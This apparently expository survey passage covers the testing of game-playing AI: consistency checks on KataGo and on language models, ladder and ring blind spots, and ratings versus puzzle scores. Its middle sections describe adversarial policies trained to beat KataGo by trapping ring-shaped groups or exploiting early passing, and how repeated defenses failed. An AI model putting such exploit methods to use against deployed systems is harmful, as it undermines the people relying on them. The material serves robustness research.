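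Testing programs with search takes far more computing time, so Lan and colleagues tested only KataGo this way, on 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. The numbers of games below are converted from the percentages they reported. An evaluation counts as wrong here if its estimate of the winning chances is off by at least 50 percentage points.

| Simulations | Losing move, one stone | Losing move, one or two stones | Wrong evaluation, one or two stones |
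|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw network) | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| 5 | 19 | 19 | 18 |
| 10 | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| 25 | 15 | 19 | 17 |
| 50 | 4 | 13 | 11 |

With five simulations, a single stone fooled KataGo in more games than with none. The number of games lost to a single stone fell from 15 with 25 simulations to 4 with 50. According to the abstract, KataGo with 50 simulations plays a losing move in 58% of games, but that is the share of games with wrong evaluations (11 of 19). The share with losing moves is 68%.

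Fifty simulations is a small budget for analysis, half that of Husna and Müller's shortest searches in Go endgames. The steep fall at 50 suggests that a normal search would avoid most of these mistakes, though there are no success rates for larger budgets. The method could also miss errors that KataGo makes at every search budget, because an example counts only if the examiner, with its 800 simulations and its hint, evaluates it correctly.

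### Why a useless stone matters to the network

The network's input includes the most recent moves as well as the stones on the board. Lan and colleagues found that many attacks succeeded because the network relied too heavily on the last move. In the position with E1, the raw network chose the right move again when the researchers entered E3 as White's last move.

They therefore averaged the network's prior with a second one, computed after changing the order of the recent moves. In the 19 games, this reduced the attack's success rate against the raw network from 84% to 58% when it used one stone, and from 100% to 89% when it used one or two. Recent moves are useful information in normal play, as they were for Riis's Nim networks, but strong players almost never waste two moves in settled territory. Some of the attack's success therefore comes from the unfamiliar move history rather than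 from errors in evaluating the stones on the board.

Lan and colleagues also tried the method in NoGo, a related game in which captures are illegal. They found losing moves in 10 of 20 games. A much weaker program, which had lost all 1,000 of its games against the program under test, could confirm the mistakes. They had no way to steer a game towards any of these positions, which an opponent would need to do to beat KataGo.

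### Language models and other agents

Recent work has applied these checks to language models, which were much less consistent than chess programs. Hu and colleagues gave pairs of equivalent chess positions, written as text, to six language models from late 2025 and asked them to evaluate each position in centipawns. Five of the six ran without step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers rotated pawnless boards by 180 degrees, the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns of each other in only 10.6% of 500 pairs for the best model and 1.6% for the worst.

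Many of these failures came from misreading the board. The models declined to evaluate 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals, usually on the grounds that the position was illegal. In 818 cases their output described one side as having more than one king, though every board had one king of each color. The test therefore measured the models' ability to read an unusual board at least as much as their ability to evaluate it.

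The average gap between rotated boards can be misleading because it includes only pairs in which a model gave both boards ordinary scores. GPT-5.1 looks the least consistent by this measure, with the largest average gap at about 2,531 centipawns, but its average covers 366 pairs and DeepSeek Chat's covers only 32. In the other pairs, DeepSeek Chat mostly declared a forced mate or gave no answer, so its average excludes most of its failures, while GPT-5.1's includes most of its own. Hu and colleagues recommend reporting the share of consistent pairs alongside any average.

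Outside board games, researchers use similar checks on agents trained by trial and error. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) describes an earlier method that reports a bug when an agent succeeds in a harder situation but then fails in an easier one. This is similar to the chess test that replaces a rook with a queen. *Gimitest* (2026) includes metamorphic testing in a general tool for trained agents, and notes that satisfying such relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

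Someone also has to come up with the relations before testing. *Learning from the Test* (2026) criticizes an earlier testing method for depending on rules written for one domain and on knowing some of the best solutions in advance. It proposes *differential testing* instead, which generally compares how different systems handle the same input. This method is easier to apply to a new task, but it misses a mistake that two systems share, because they will still agree.

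## Ladders and ring-shaped groups: how strong Go programs lose games

Lan and colleagues could make KataGo misjudge a position by adding pointless stones, but no opponent could have forced it into that position. Strong Go programs also misjudge two patterns that arise in legal play: ladders, which players learn about as beginners, and large groups of stones that form a ring. An opponent who sets out to create such a ring can beat a program far stronger than any professional.

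### Liberties, ladders and rings

A stone's *liberties* are the empty points directly next to it. Adjacent stones of the same color form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

In a *ladder*, Black puts a white stone in atari and White extends it, which gives the group two liberties. Black fills one of them, putting the group in atari again, and White extends again. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If it reaches the edge, White runs out of liberties and loses the whole group. If another white stone is in the way, White connects to it and escapes, and Black's stones along the path become easy to attack. Whether Black should start a ladder can therefore depend on a single stone on the far side of the board.

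Facebook AI (2019) says human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead. In a ladder this is easy because almost every move is forced. A tree search can do the same only if the network already assigns high probability to the forced moves. If 90% of the simulations that reach each position continue with the forced move, about 68 out of 1,600 will follow a ladder for 30 moves. At 70%, fewer than one in 40,000 will.

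A group can also be safe without running away. If it surrounds two separate empty points, called *eyes*, the opponent cannot fill both at once and so cannot capture it. A ring-shaped group loops around some enemy stones and connects back to itself. It can run out of liberties if the enemy stones inside survive and others surround it from outside, even though its size may make it look secure.

### ELF OpenGo's ladders

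In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) describe a version of AlphaZero for Go that they built at Facebook and released to the public. An early version of their program won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, including Shin Jinseo, then ranked fifth.

To test ladders, they collected 100 games that each contained a ladder from a server where Go programs play each other. They had entered an early version of their own program on the same server. From each game they took the position that decided the ladder. Rotating and reflecting these positions produced 800 boards, but still only 100 different situations.

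They then measured how often the network made ladder mistakes during training. Training ran in three stages of 500,000 updates, each with smaller adjustments to the network than the last. Ladder play generally improved within a stage, got worse after the switch to smaller adjustments, and then recovered. Tian and colleagues plot the mistake rate but give no percentages in the text. They report that mistakes continued late in training. Raising the search budget from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. In their other tests, doubling the budget added about 200 Elo points, so this fourfold increase should have made the program about 400 points stronger overall.

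The program's self-play rating rose fairly steadily over the same period, with none of these setbacks. That rating compared each network only with the one saved before it, so it could rise even if the program got worse against older opponents. A rating based on a tournament among all the saved networks showed a decline between 300,000 and 400,000 updates that did not appear in the self-play rating.

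In the games against professionals, too, ELF OpenGo's estimate of its chances of winning sometimes dropped suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage each time but could not keep it, so the match score of 20–0 does not reflect these mistakes.

Tian and colleagues suspect that the network memorizes particular ladders instead of learning the general rule. It is a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information only from neighboring points, so information about a distant stone must pass through many layers. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) later tested trained networks for knowledge of ladders. It added a small extra output to each network, left the rest unchanged, and trained the output to predict whether the stones in a ladder would escape. The test used 1,655,000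 ladders from online games, half of which ended in escape. The results agreed with the earlier finding that programs of this type struggle to recognize ladders fully.

KataGo's input helps it with ladders by marking the stones that a ladder can capture, but nobody had given it similar help with ring-shaped groups.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker started from random play and faced a series of increasingly strong, fixed KataGo networks. It learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. The attacker could run that network on any position but could not see the numbers inside it.

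The earliest successful attack exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, it could lose the points for territory that still contained a few enemy stones. Without search, KataGo passed too early and lost 247 of 250 test games. After its last move before passing, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% every time.

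Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while it still had useful moves, and trained another attacker. This one learned to capture rings. It also beat KataGo without the restriction on passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

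The researchers estimate that with only 128 visits, this KataGo network plays better than any human. More search helps it against the attacker, but it still loses most games at ten million visits, which is impractical because a move can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware.

The attacker is a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It trained on about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million, and its training used 14% as much computing power.

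### One game, up to the capture

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player on the team, analyzed a game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The attacker, playing White, made poor moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Pelrine agreed that a strong human would have had a large advantage in the same position.

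At move 20, White began to build a small group in one corner that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White stayed near the edges, so Black came to dominate the center. At move 74, White began to use the small group in a trap. Over more than 100 moves, White surrounded the black stones in the top left, which had looped around the group and joined into a ring.

Black could still have saved the ring just before move 189, with a move that Pelrine thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found. Black played elsewhere, and White's move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The game continued for another 109 moves, but Black could not recover.

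The written analysis gives no further estimates from this game, but Wang and colleagues describe the usual pattern. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of a game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In another, randomly chosen game, the estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The attacker's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

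They also scored KataGo's forecasts over many games as −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual result. An estimate of 50% scores 0.69, while 99% confidence in the wrong winner scores 4.6. In the games KataGo lost, its average score was much worse than in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

### More search at the decisive move

Pelrine then reviewed ten lost games and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo had played the wrong move in all ten with 1,600 visits. When the researchers searched the same positions again with more visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

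These positions came from games against an earlier attacker. The final attacker trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits and set traps that were harder to detect. In 25 games won by the earlier attacker, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 games that the final attacker won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves, so the search had to go deeper to reach the capture.

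The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits for each. It still chose a losing move in all five, so these are blind spots in the strictest sense. A strong human player, not a solver, provided the reference answers. They are more convincing than judgments about a quiet position would be, because the disputed moves lead to the capture of a huge group within a few turns.

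### What is known about the cause

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself was the problem by building pairs of almost identical positions. They changed the color of one or two stones, or moved one stone by a single point, to break the ring without changing who was winning or which moves were best. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently. This consistency check shows that their evaluations depend on whether the ring is complete, even when that doesn't affect the correct answer.

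The researchers also compared the network's internal activity on the two boards. The clearest differences were in two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26, more than halfway through the network. A later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions differed from the old one in the same channels. Moving a stone did not produce these differences when the ring was already broken. The researchers caution that these channels may only reflect an error that begins in earlier layers.

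The cause of the network's error is not yet known. David Wu, KataGo's author, suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network's design was responsible by training a Go program with a transformer, which is not limited to neighboring points. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. An attacker retrained against it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

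The weakness can therefore occur without convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that plays only copies of itself gains little from exploring such positions. Their experiment does not test this directly, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

Other Go programs also have this weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Pelrine learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each was playing with 100,000 visits.

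### Why a rating could not show it

By the Elo formula, the attacker's 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to a rating 400 × log₁₀(0.973/0.027), or about 620 points, above KataGo's. Yet novices beat the attacker, and KataGo would beat those novices every time. No set of ratings can describe all three results, because the attacker would have to be rated above KataGo, KataGo above the novices, and the novices above the attacker.

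KataGo's rating came mostly from games among its own networks, which seldom form these rings and share the misjudgment when they do. Adding the attacker to the pool would have lowered KataGo's rating by an amount that depended on how many games the two played. The lower rating would also have looked like slightly weaker play in general, although KataGo played as well as before against everyone else. As far as Wang and colleagues know, even years of use by professionals and amateurs had not exposed the weakness.

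### Training on the known positions

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. He had picked these by hand from the attacker's games and added contrasting examples, such as the same group with a different number of liberties. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 5.9% of games against KataGo's raw network and none of 400 against KataGo with search.

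Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. In one game, the ring was at the middle of a side instead of in a corner. The retrained attacker's win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97.3% to 55.8%, so the two versions of KataGo had related but different weaknesses.

Wu kept adding positions, including some from later attacks, and Tseng and colleagues report that the share of games starting from them grew to a few tenths of a percent. New attackers still succeeded. The table also includes two of Tseng and colleagues' own defenses, the transformer and a network trained through nine rounds of attack and repair.

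| Network under attack | Its visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The figure for KataGo with 100,000 visits comes from only 40 games, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attacker won seven of them. The rows also don't establish a trend, because the attackers differed in training time and starting point.

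The nine-round defense is the most thorough test of whether enough practice would fix the weakness. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the improved defender. With at least 16 visits, the defender usually beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. The final defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to attacks it had seen. An evaluator who tested it only on those attacks would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

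A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, then won 81% of games against the final one at 512 visits, having used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender. It won only 4% when the defender had 4,096 visits, so the repair had helped, but the ninth-round attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

*Iterated adversarial training* describes the end of one of these games, in which the attacker threatened to cut the ring in two at move 217. The defender connected its stones at moves 218 and 220. Connecting is usually a sound answer to a threatened cut, but here each connection used up some of the ring's liberties and hastened the capture. The defender made another mistake at move 222, and the attacker captured the whole ring with move 223.

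All the attackers of the nine-round defense used rings, which varied in size, location and the shape of the stones inside. Tseng and colleagues consider these differences subtle to a human and no harder to defend against. One attacker of the December 2023 KataGo instead set up positions where KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbade the recapture, and a dead group of the attacker's came back to life. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, although KataGo's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

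Defending against a fixed attack took comparatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe, but producing that collection would require a way to find attacks with much less computing power.

### What KataGo still gets wrong

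In an undated interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". The safety of a ring can depend on how many liberties each side has, which of them they share, the size of the eyes, and fights with nearby groups. These factors combine in too many ways to cover with hand-made examples, so Wu expects that the network will still misjudge some large ring with the right details.

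Wu says rings are difficult partly because the usual test for an eye can fail in them. Players judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is normally false, meaning the opponent can eventually force the player to fill it. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real. People find this confusing too, but Wu says they usually understand it after a few examples, whereas the network needs a great many.

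KataGo also has trouble with other rare positions, such as problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. In this problem, a string of more than a dozen stones is in atari, but the opponent cannot safely capture it yet. Wu describes a normally trained network as basically hopeless here. He trained a version of KataGo from this one position for a week, and it found promising new moves that enthusiasts then spent months studying. Shih and colleagues say that such efforts have not settled the problem, so there is no reference answer to check the improved network against.

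### Shin Jinseo's match in 2026

Shin Jinseo, then ranked first in the world, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, reports that Shin resigned the first game on July 17 after 245 moves. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, calls it a crushing defeat that followed an unexpected early move by KataGo. Shin won the second game on July 19 by 4.5 points, after 290 moves and almost five hours. 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, reports that he won the last game on July 21 by 11.5 points in 221 moves, which gave him the match 2–1.

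천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, states that Shin had a two-stone handicap in the July 19 game, meaning he began with two black stones on the board. He also played Black in the other two games, as the player who receives a handicap always does, which suggests but does not establish that the same terms applied in all three.

The match is some evidence of how far KataGo is ahead of the best human player, and two stones may be close to the right handicap. Three games are too few to measure this precisely, and a win with a handicap is not evidence of a blind spot. In the experiments that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, by contrast, Pelrine gave a KataGo-based program nine stones, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone, and still won by capturing a ring-shaped group.

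## Do scores on positions predict results in games?

### Awari: marking a match after the game was solved

The African board game Awari is a good test of this question because researchers solved it two years after two leading programs played a match. Players take turns picking up the stones from one of their six pits and sowing them one by one around the board, sometimes capturing stones from the opponent's pits. Whoever captures more than 24 of the 48 stones wins. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) calculated the result of all 889 billion positions and found that perfect play leads to a draw.

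They then checked the eight games that the programs Marvin and Softwari played at the 2000 Computer Olympiad in London. The positions are those the programs reached before the number of stones fell to 34, and nobody chose them for their difficulty. The games stopped at 34 stones because both programs had complete tables for the rest. A move counts as right only if it leads to as many captures as possible, so a wrong move does not always change who wins.

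The surprisingly low scores that Husna and Müller mention came from this match, in which Marvin chose the right move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%. Marvin still won 4.5–3.5. The two measures conflict only weakly here. Each program made nearly 200 moves, so the difference in accuracy is about ten moves, and chance could easily explain both that difference and a one-point margin over eight games.

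The last game shows a more general problem with counting mistakes, which is that the count ignores how many points each mistake loses. Marvin won despite making 13 wrong moves. Romein and Bal's annotations show only 12 by Softwari, but those gave away 22 points in total, while Marvin's gave away 18. The four-point difference matches the final score of 26–22. Over the whole match, Marvin lost an average of 0.27 points per move and Softwari 0.25, so the programs were closer than their percentages suggest. Romein and Bal estimate that either would lose by about 27–21 against perfect play.

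### Test suites that turn a score into a rating

Chess programmers have long wanted to estimate a program's strength from a few positions instead of hundreds of games. In 1982, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko published a test of 24 positions. Half require a tactical move and half a "lever", a pawn move that challenges the opponent's pawns. According to Kopec Chess' *Bratko-Kopec Test*, the player has two minutes per position and can suggest up to four moves, earning a full point if the best move is listed first and less if it comes later. The same source describes the test as "very reliable" in matching the ratings of people and machines.

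In *The Bratko-Kopec Test Recalibrated*, Benn and Kopec tested six programs and used an existing table to convert their scores to ratings. In that table, a score of 9 to 12 meant a rating of 2000 to 2199, and 13 to 16 meant 2200 to 2399. Four of the programs also had ratings from a Swedish list, based on hundreds of games each. The test put these four in the same order as the list, with two of them tied, but gave ratings about 170 to 260 points too high. Benn and Kopec propose adjusting the table, which would correct the overestimate. The matching order is weak support for the test, since a random order of four programs would agree with it one time in 12.

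Earlier results fit the table worse. Marsland's *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited* reprints scores from 1981 in which Chaos, rated 1820, scored 6 points and Duchess, rated 1850, scored 16.5. It also lists results for 21 programs from around the time of the 1989 computer world championship. Deep Thought, the champion, solved 17 positions, fewer than four of the other programs. Awit, which played endgames badly, solved 16, as many as the much stronger Hitech.

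The small number of positions is part of the problem. If the 24 were a random sample, a score of 14 would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, enough to move a program into a neighboring rating band. The choice of positions matters too. BBChess' *EPD test 14.12.2006* (2006) reports that three other suites, of 27 to 35 positions, gave the same program on the same computer ratings of 2691, 2282 and 2440.

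Programmers can also tune a program to a published test. Benn and Kopec listed tuning and faster computers as possible reasons why scores had risen since 1982, but they did not measure the effect of tuning. Marsland thought that the best programs of 1989 could be tuned to solve all 12 tactical positions, though this might weaken their general play. He also thought that programmers had learned from the lever positions how much pawn knowledge their programs lacked, and that the harder tactical positions had encouraged better methods of searching forced lines. He concluded that the test is too small and narrow to estimate strength but still helps programmers find gaps in a program's knowledge.

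### Professional moves as the answer key

Researchers often score a Go program by the share of professionals' moves it predicts. *Analyzing the impact of knowledge and search in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Haqiqat, 2018), a University of Alberta thesis, compared this measure with playing strength in versions of Fuego, a Go program that predates AlphaGo and evaluates positions by playing quick random games to the end. Haqiqat tested each version's predictions on the moves in 4,621 professional games and had 11 of the versions play 100-game matches against one another.

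In the table, "features" means move preferences that Fuego learned from simple properties, such as distance to the last stone. The "unguided" versions search without these preferences.

| First version | Moves predicted | Second version | Moves predicted | First version's wins in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only, no search | 30.7% | Unguided, 1,000 simulations | 17.7% | 2 |
| Quick-game rules only, no search | 21.6% | Unguided, 100 simulations | 12.1% | 0 |
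| Full Fuego, 100 simulations | 32.2% | Full Fuego, 300 simulations | 32.9% | 2 |
| Full Fuego, 300 simulations | 32.9% | Full Fuego, 1,000 simulations | 33.4% | 0 |

In the first two rows, the better predictor lost almost every game. In the other two rows, tripling the search made the program much stronger but barely changed its predictions. With 10,000 simulations, the prediction rate fell to 29.9%, but Haqiqat did not play matches with that version.

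Breaking the games into stages explains some of this. During the first 200 moves, full Fuego predicted professionals' moves clearly better with 1,000 simulations than with 100, but between moves 251 and 300 it did worse with 1,000. By then the game is usually decided, and many moves keep the win. Fuego maximizes its chance of winning and will give up points for a move that looks safe, which professionals seldom do. The features learned from professional games also influence the search less as the number of simulations grows.

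Prediction still has some use as a measure. Haqiqat and Müller (2018), in a shorter paper with the same title as the thesis, list methods whose prediction rates rose over time from 34.9% to 58%, and note that better knowledge has generally led to stronger play. The measure works better for comparing similar networks than for comparing a network with a search. It can be misleading even among networks, as when AlphaGo Zero correctly predicted fewer of professionals' moves than a network trained on human games.

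### Estimating a rating from the moves of real games

Another approach is to judge every move in a player's games. The attraction, as Regan (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, is that a professional may play only 50 games in a year but make about 1,500 important decisions in them. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used the chess program Rybka 3 to evaluate the available moves in thousands of games between people with similar ratings. They left out the first eight turns and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

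Their model gives each move a probability that depends on how much worse it is than the best one. If p₀ is the probability of the best move, another move i has the probability

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where yᵢ = e^(−(δᵢ/s)^c).

Here δᵢ is the difference in evaluation between the two moves, scaled so that it counts for less when one side is well ahead. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, which determines p₀. The parameters s and c describe the player. A small s means the player notices small differences, and a large c means the player reliably avoids bad moves.

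Suppose a player in an equal position has two legal moves, one of which loses a pawn. With the values of s and c that Regan and Haworth found for players rated 2700, the model gives the bad move a probability of about 11%. For players rated 1600, it gives about 21%. The players' actual moves from 2006 to 2009 also differed less than their ratings might suggest:

| Players' rating | Moves matching Rybka's first choice | Average error per move, in scaled pawns |
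|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2100 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

By the Elo formula, a player rated 1600 would score about one point in 560 games against a player rated 2700. Yet the group rated 1600 chose Rybka's favorite move only 13 percentage points less often than the group rated 2700. Small differences per move add up over a game. Similarly, KataGo made few mistakes in Go endgames, but they limited it to winning 90.8% of its matches against the solver. Error size separates the two rating groups more clearly, with the weaker group's average error more than twice as large.

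To turn errors into a rating, Regan first fits s and c to a player's games. The model then predicts the average error E that such a player would make on a fixed set of championship positions, and the rating is

3571 − 15,413 × E.

Using the same set of positions for everyone partly corrects for the fact that some players faced harder positions. For large groups of games from 2006 to 2009, the estimates were within 25 points of the players' ratings from 2100 to 2700, but 91 points too low at 2000. Regan had fitted the formula to the groups rated 2200 to 2700, so the close agreement there is not an independent test. For nearly 52,000 moves from the strongest tournaments since 1996, the estimate was 2742 and the players' average rating was 2760.

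Single events vary much more. For a 2006 tournament with 844 moves, the estimate was 2485, compared with an average rating of 2730, and even the top of Regan's wider margin of error was only 2685. The gap is not necessarily an error in the method, because the players may have played below their usual level in that tournament, which a rating from many earlier games would not show.

### When the judge is not perfect

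This method counts a move as an error when Rybka scores it below its own top choice. Regan and Haworth wanted a reference program far stronger than the players, but they estimated Rybka's strength at the search depth they used at only 2650 to 2700, below that of world champions. A player who always chose Rybka's top move, as Rybka itself would at that depth, would have an average error of 0 and a rating of 3571, about 900 points above Rybka's estimated strength. If a player saw further than Rybka, some of that player's best moves would count as errors. The method therefore works best for players well below the reference program's level, and it cannot rank top programs without a stronger program to evaluate their moves.

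Deciding what counts as a mistake would still be difficult with a stronger judge. The judge may score one move above another when both lead to the same result, and a player who chooses the lower-scored move has not necessarily made a mistake.

In *Strength Estimation in the Game of Go*, Neubauer (2024) fed KataGo's internal description of the positions and moves from players' recent games into a second network, which learned to predict who would win their next game. The method does not grade moves by whether KataGo prefers them. The score is the average logarithm of the probability given to the actual winner. Giving each player a 50% chance scores −0.69, and values closer to 0 are better.

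Over all the test games, the network scored −0.58, about the same as Glicko-2, a rating system that uses only wins and losses. For players with few earlier games, the network scored −0.55 and Glicko-2 scored −0.64, equivalent to giving the actual winner a probability of about 58% and 53% in every game. Moves therefore help prediction most when players have few earlier results. The network may have learned to recognize the habits strong players share as well as the quality of their moves, so it might not work for a program with an unusual style.

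### Difficulty of the position and skill of the player

Checking moves against endgame tables avoids relying on an imperfect judge. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used the tables to check people's moves in positions with up to six pieces. They collected 24.6 million such decisions by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 from international tournaments. They counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened the player's result under perfect play, as Haque, Wei and Müller later did for Leela.

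They measured a position's difficulty by its *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are blunders. This is also the chance that a random move would be a mistake, the figure missing from the studies of Leela's and KataGo's endgames. If β is the blunder potential, a simple formula roughly predicts how often people blunder:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose a given sound move than a given blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The formula gives amateurs a blunder rate of 2.8% at a blunder potential of 0.3, and tournament players a rate of 8.3% at 0.9. An evaluator who tested the amateurs at 0.3 and the tournament players at 0.9 would conclude that the amateurs were better. The same reversal appears in the real data, where players rated 2700 blundered more often at 0.9 than players rated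 1200 did at 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether an amateur would blunder. Half of the examples were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information given to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

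These percentages do not divide human error into shares caused by difficulty, skill and time. They also depend on the sample, which mixed very easy and very hard positions from games with three minutes per player. When the researchers analyzed 25 common positions separately, predictions based on the player's rating alone were correct 62% of the time. Skill therefore matters more when everyone faces the same decision. Even then, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones in a few common positions.

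The results suggest comparing agents on identical positions, or at least on sets with similar blunder potential. Otherwise the same program can look excellent or poor, as Stockfish did on the Lichess puzzles and the Penrose positions. For programs, matching blunder potential may not be enough. Leela erred most often at rare decision depths, so how often a program has met similar positions in training may also matter.

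### Puzzle scores and ratings of networks without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured puzzle scores and ratings for the same chess programs. At Google DeepMind, they trained transformers to imitate Stockfish's evaluations of 15 billion moves from human games. Their networks choose the move with the best predicted result, without searching. The puzzle test used 10,000 Lichess positions and required the entire solution. The programs also played a tournament with 400 games between each pair. The table gives eight of the 11 entrants:

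| Program | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, prior only | 56.1% | 1777 |
| Leela, prior only | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Small transformer (9 million parameters) | 88.9% | 2025 |
| Large transformer (270 million parameters) | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, value estimate only | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 99.8% | 2711 |

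Across all 11 programs, the rankings by puzzle score and by rating are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean the same order). Puzzles separate strong programs from weak ones well, but programs with similar puzzle scores can differ in playing strength. Leela's prior and the small transformer solved almost the same share of puzzles, yet Leela's prior was rated 267 points higher, which implies that it would score 82% against the transformer. The large transformer solved many more puzzles than Leela's prior, but their ratings were close. Puzzles also become too easy to measure further improvement once a program solves nearly all of them.

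The large transformer's rating on Lichess depended heavily on its opponents. In fast games it reached 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons:

- People often resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network more chances to go wrong.
- The two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale.
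- The network makes occasional tactical mistakes that programs may punish more reliably.

The first explanation involves a weakness that puzzles are unlikely to reveal. Like Lovering and colleagues' Hex agent, the network cannot rank moves that all seem certain to win, so it may switch between plans without finishing the game. To limit this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when both programs evaluated all five as winning. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect a little help from a searching program in the positions where the network had the most trouble finishing.

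A short match can be even weaker evidence of strength than a puzzle score. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network, playing from its prior alone, won all five games against a person rated above 2100. Ignoring draws, a player only 200 points stronger than the opponent would win all five about a quarter of the time.

### Language models

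Ruoss and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and had a Lichess rating of 1755 against programs. AlphaZero's prior had a similar tournament rating, 1777, but solved only 56.1%. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct received the full list of moves leading to each position, because this reduces its errors about where the pieces are. Its score therefore may not carry over to composed positions, which have no earlier moves to supply. Ruoss and colleagues left out GPT-4 because it had struggled in earlier tests to finish a game without making an illegal move.

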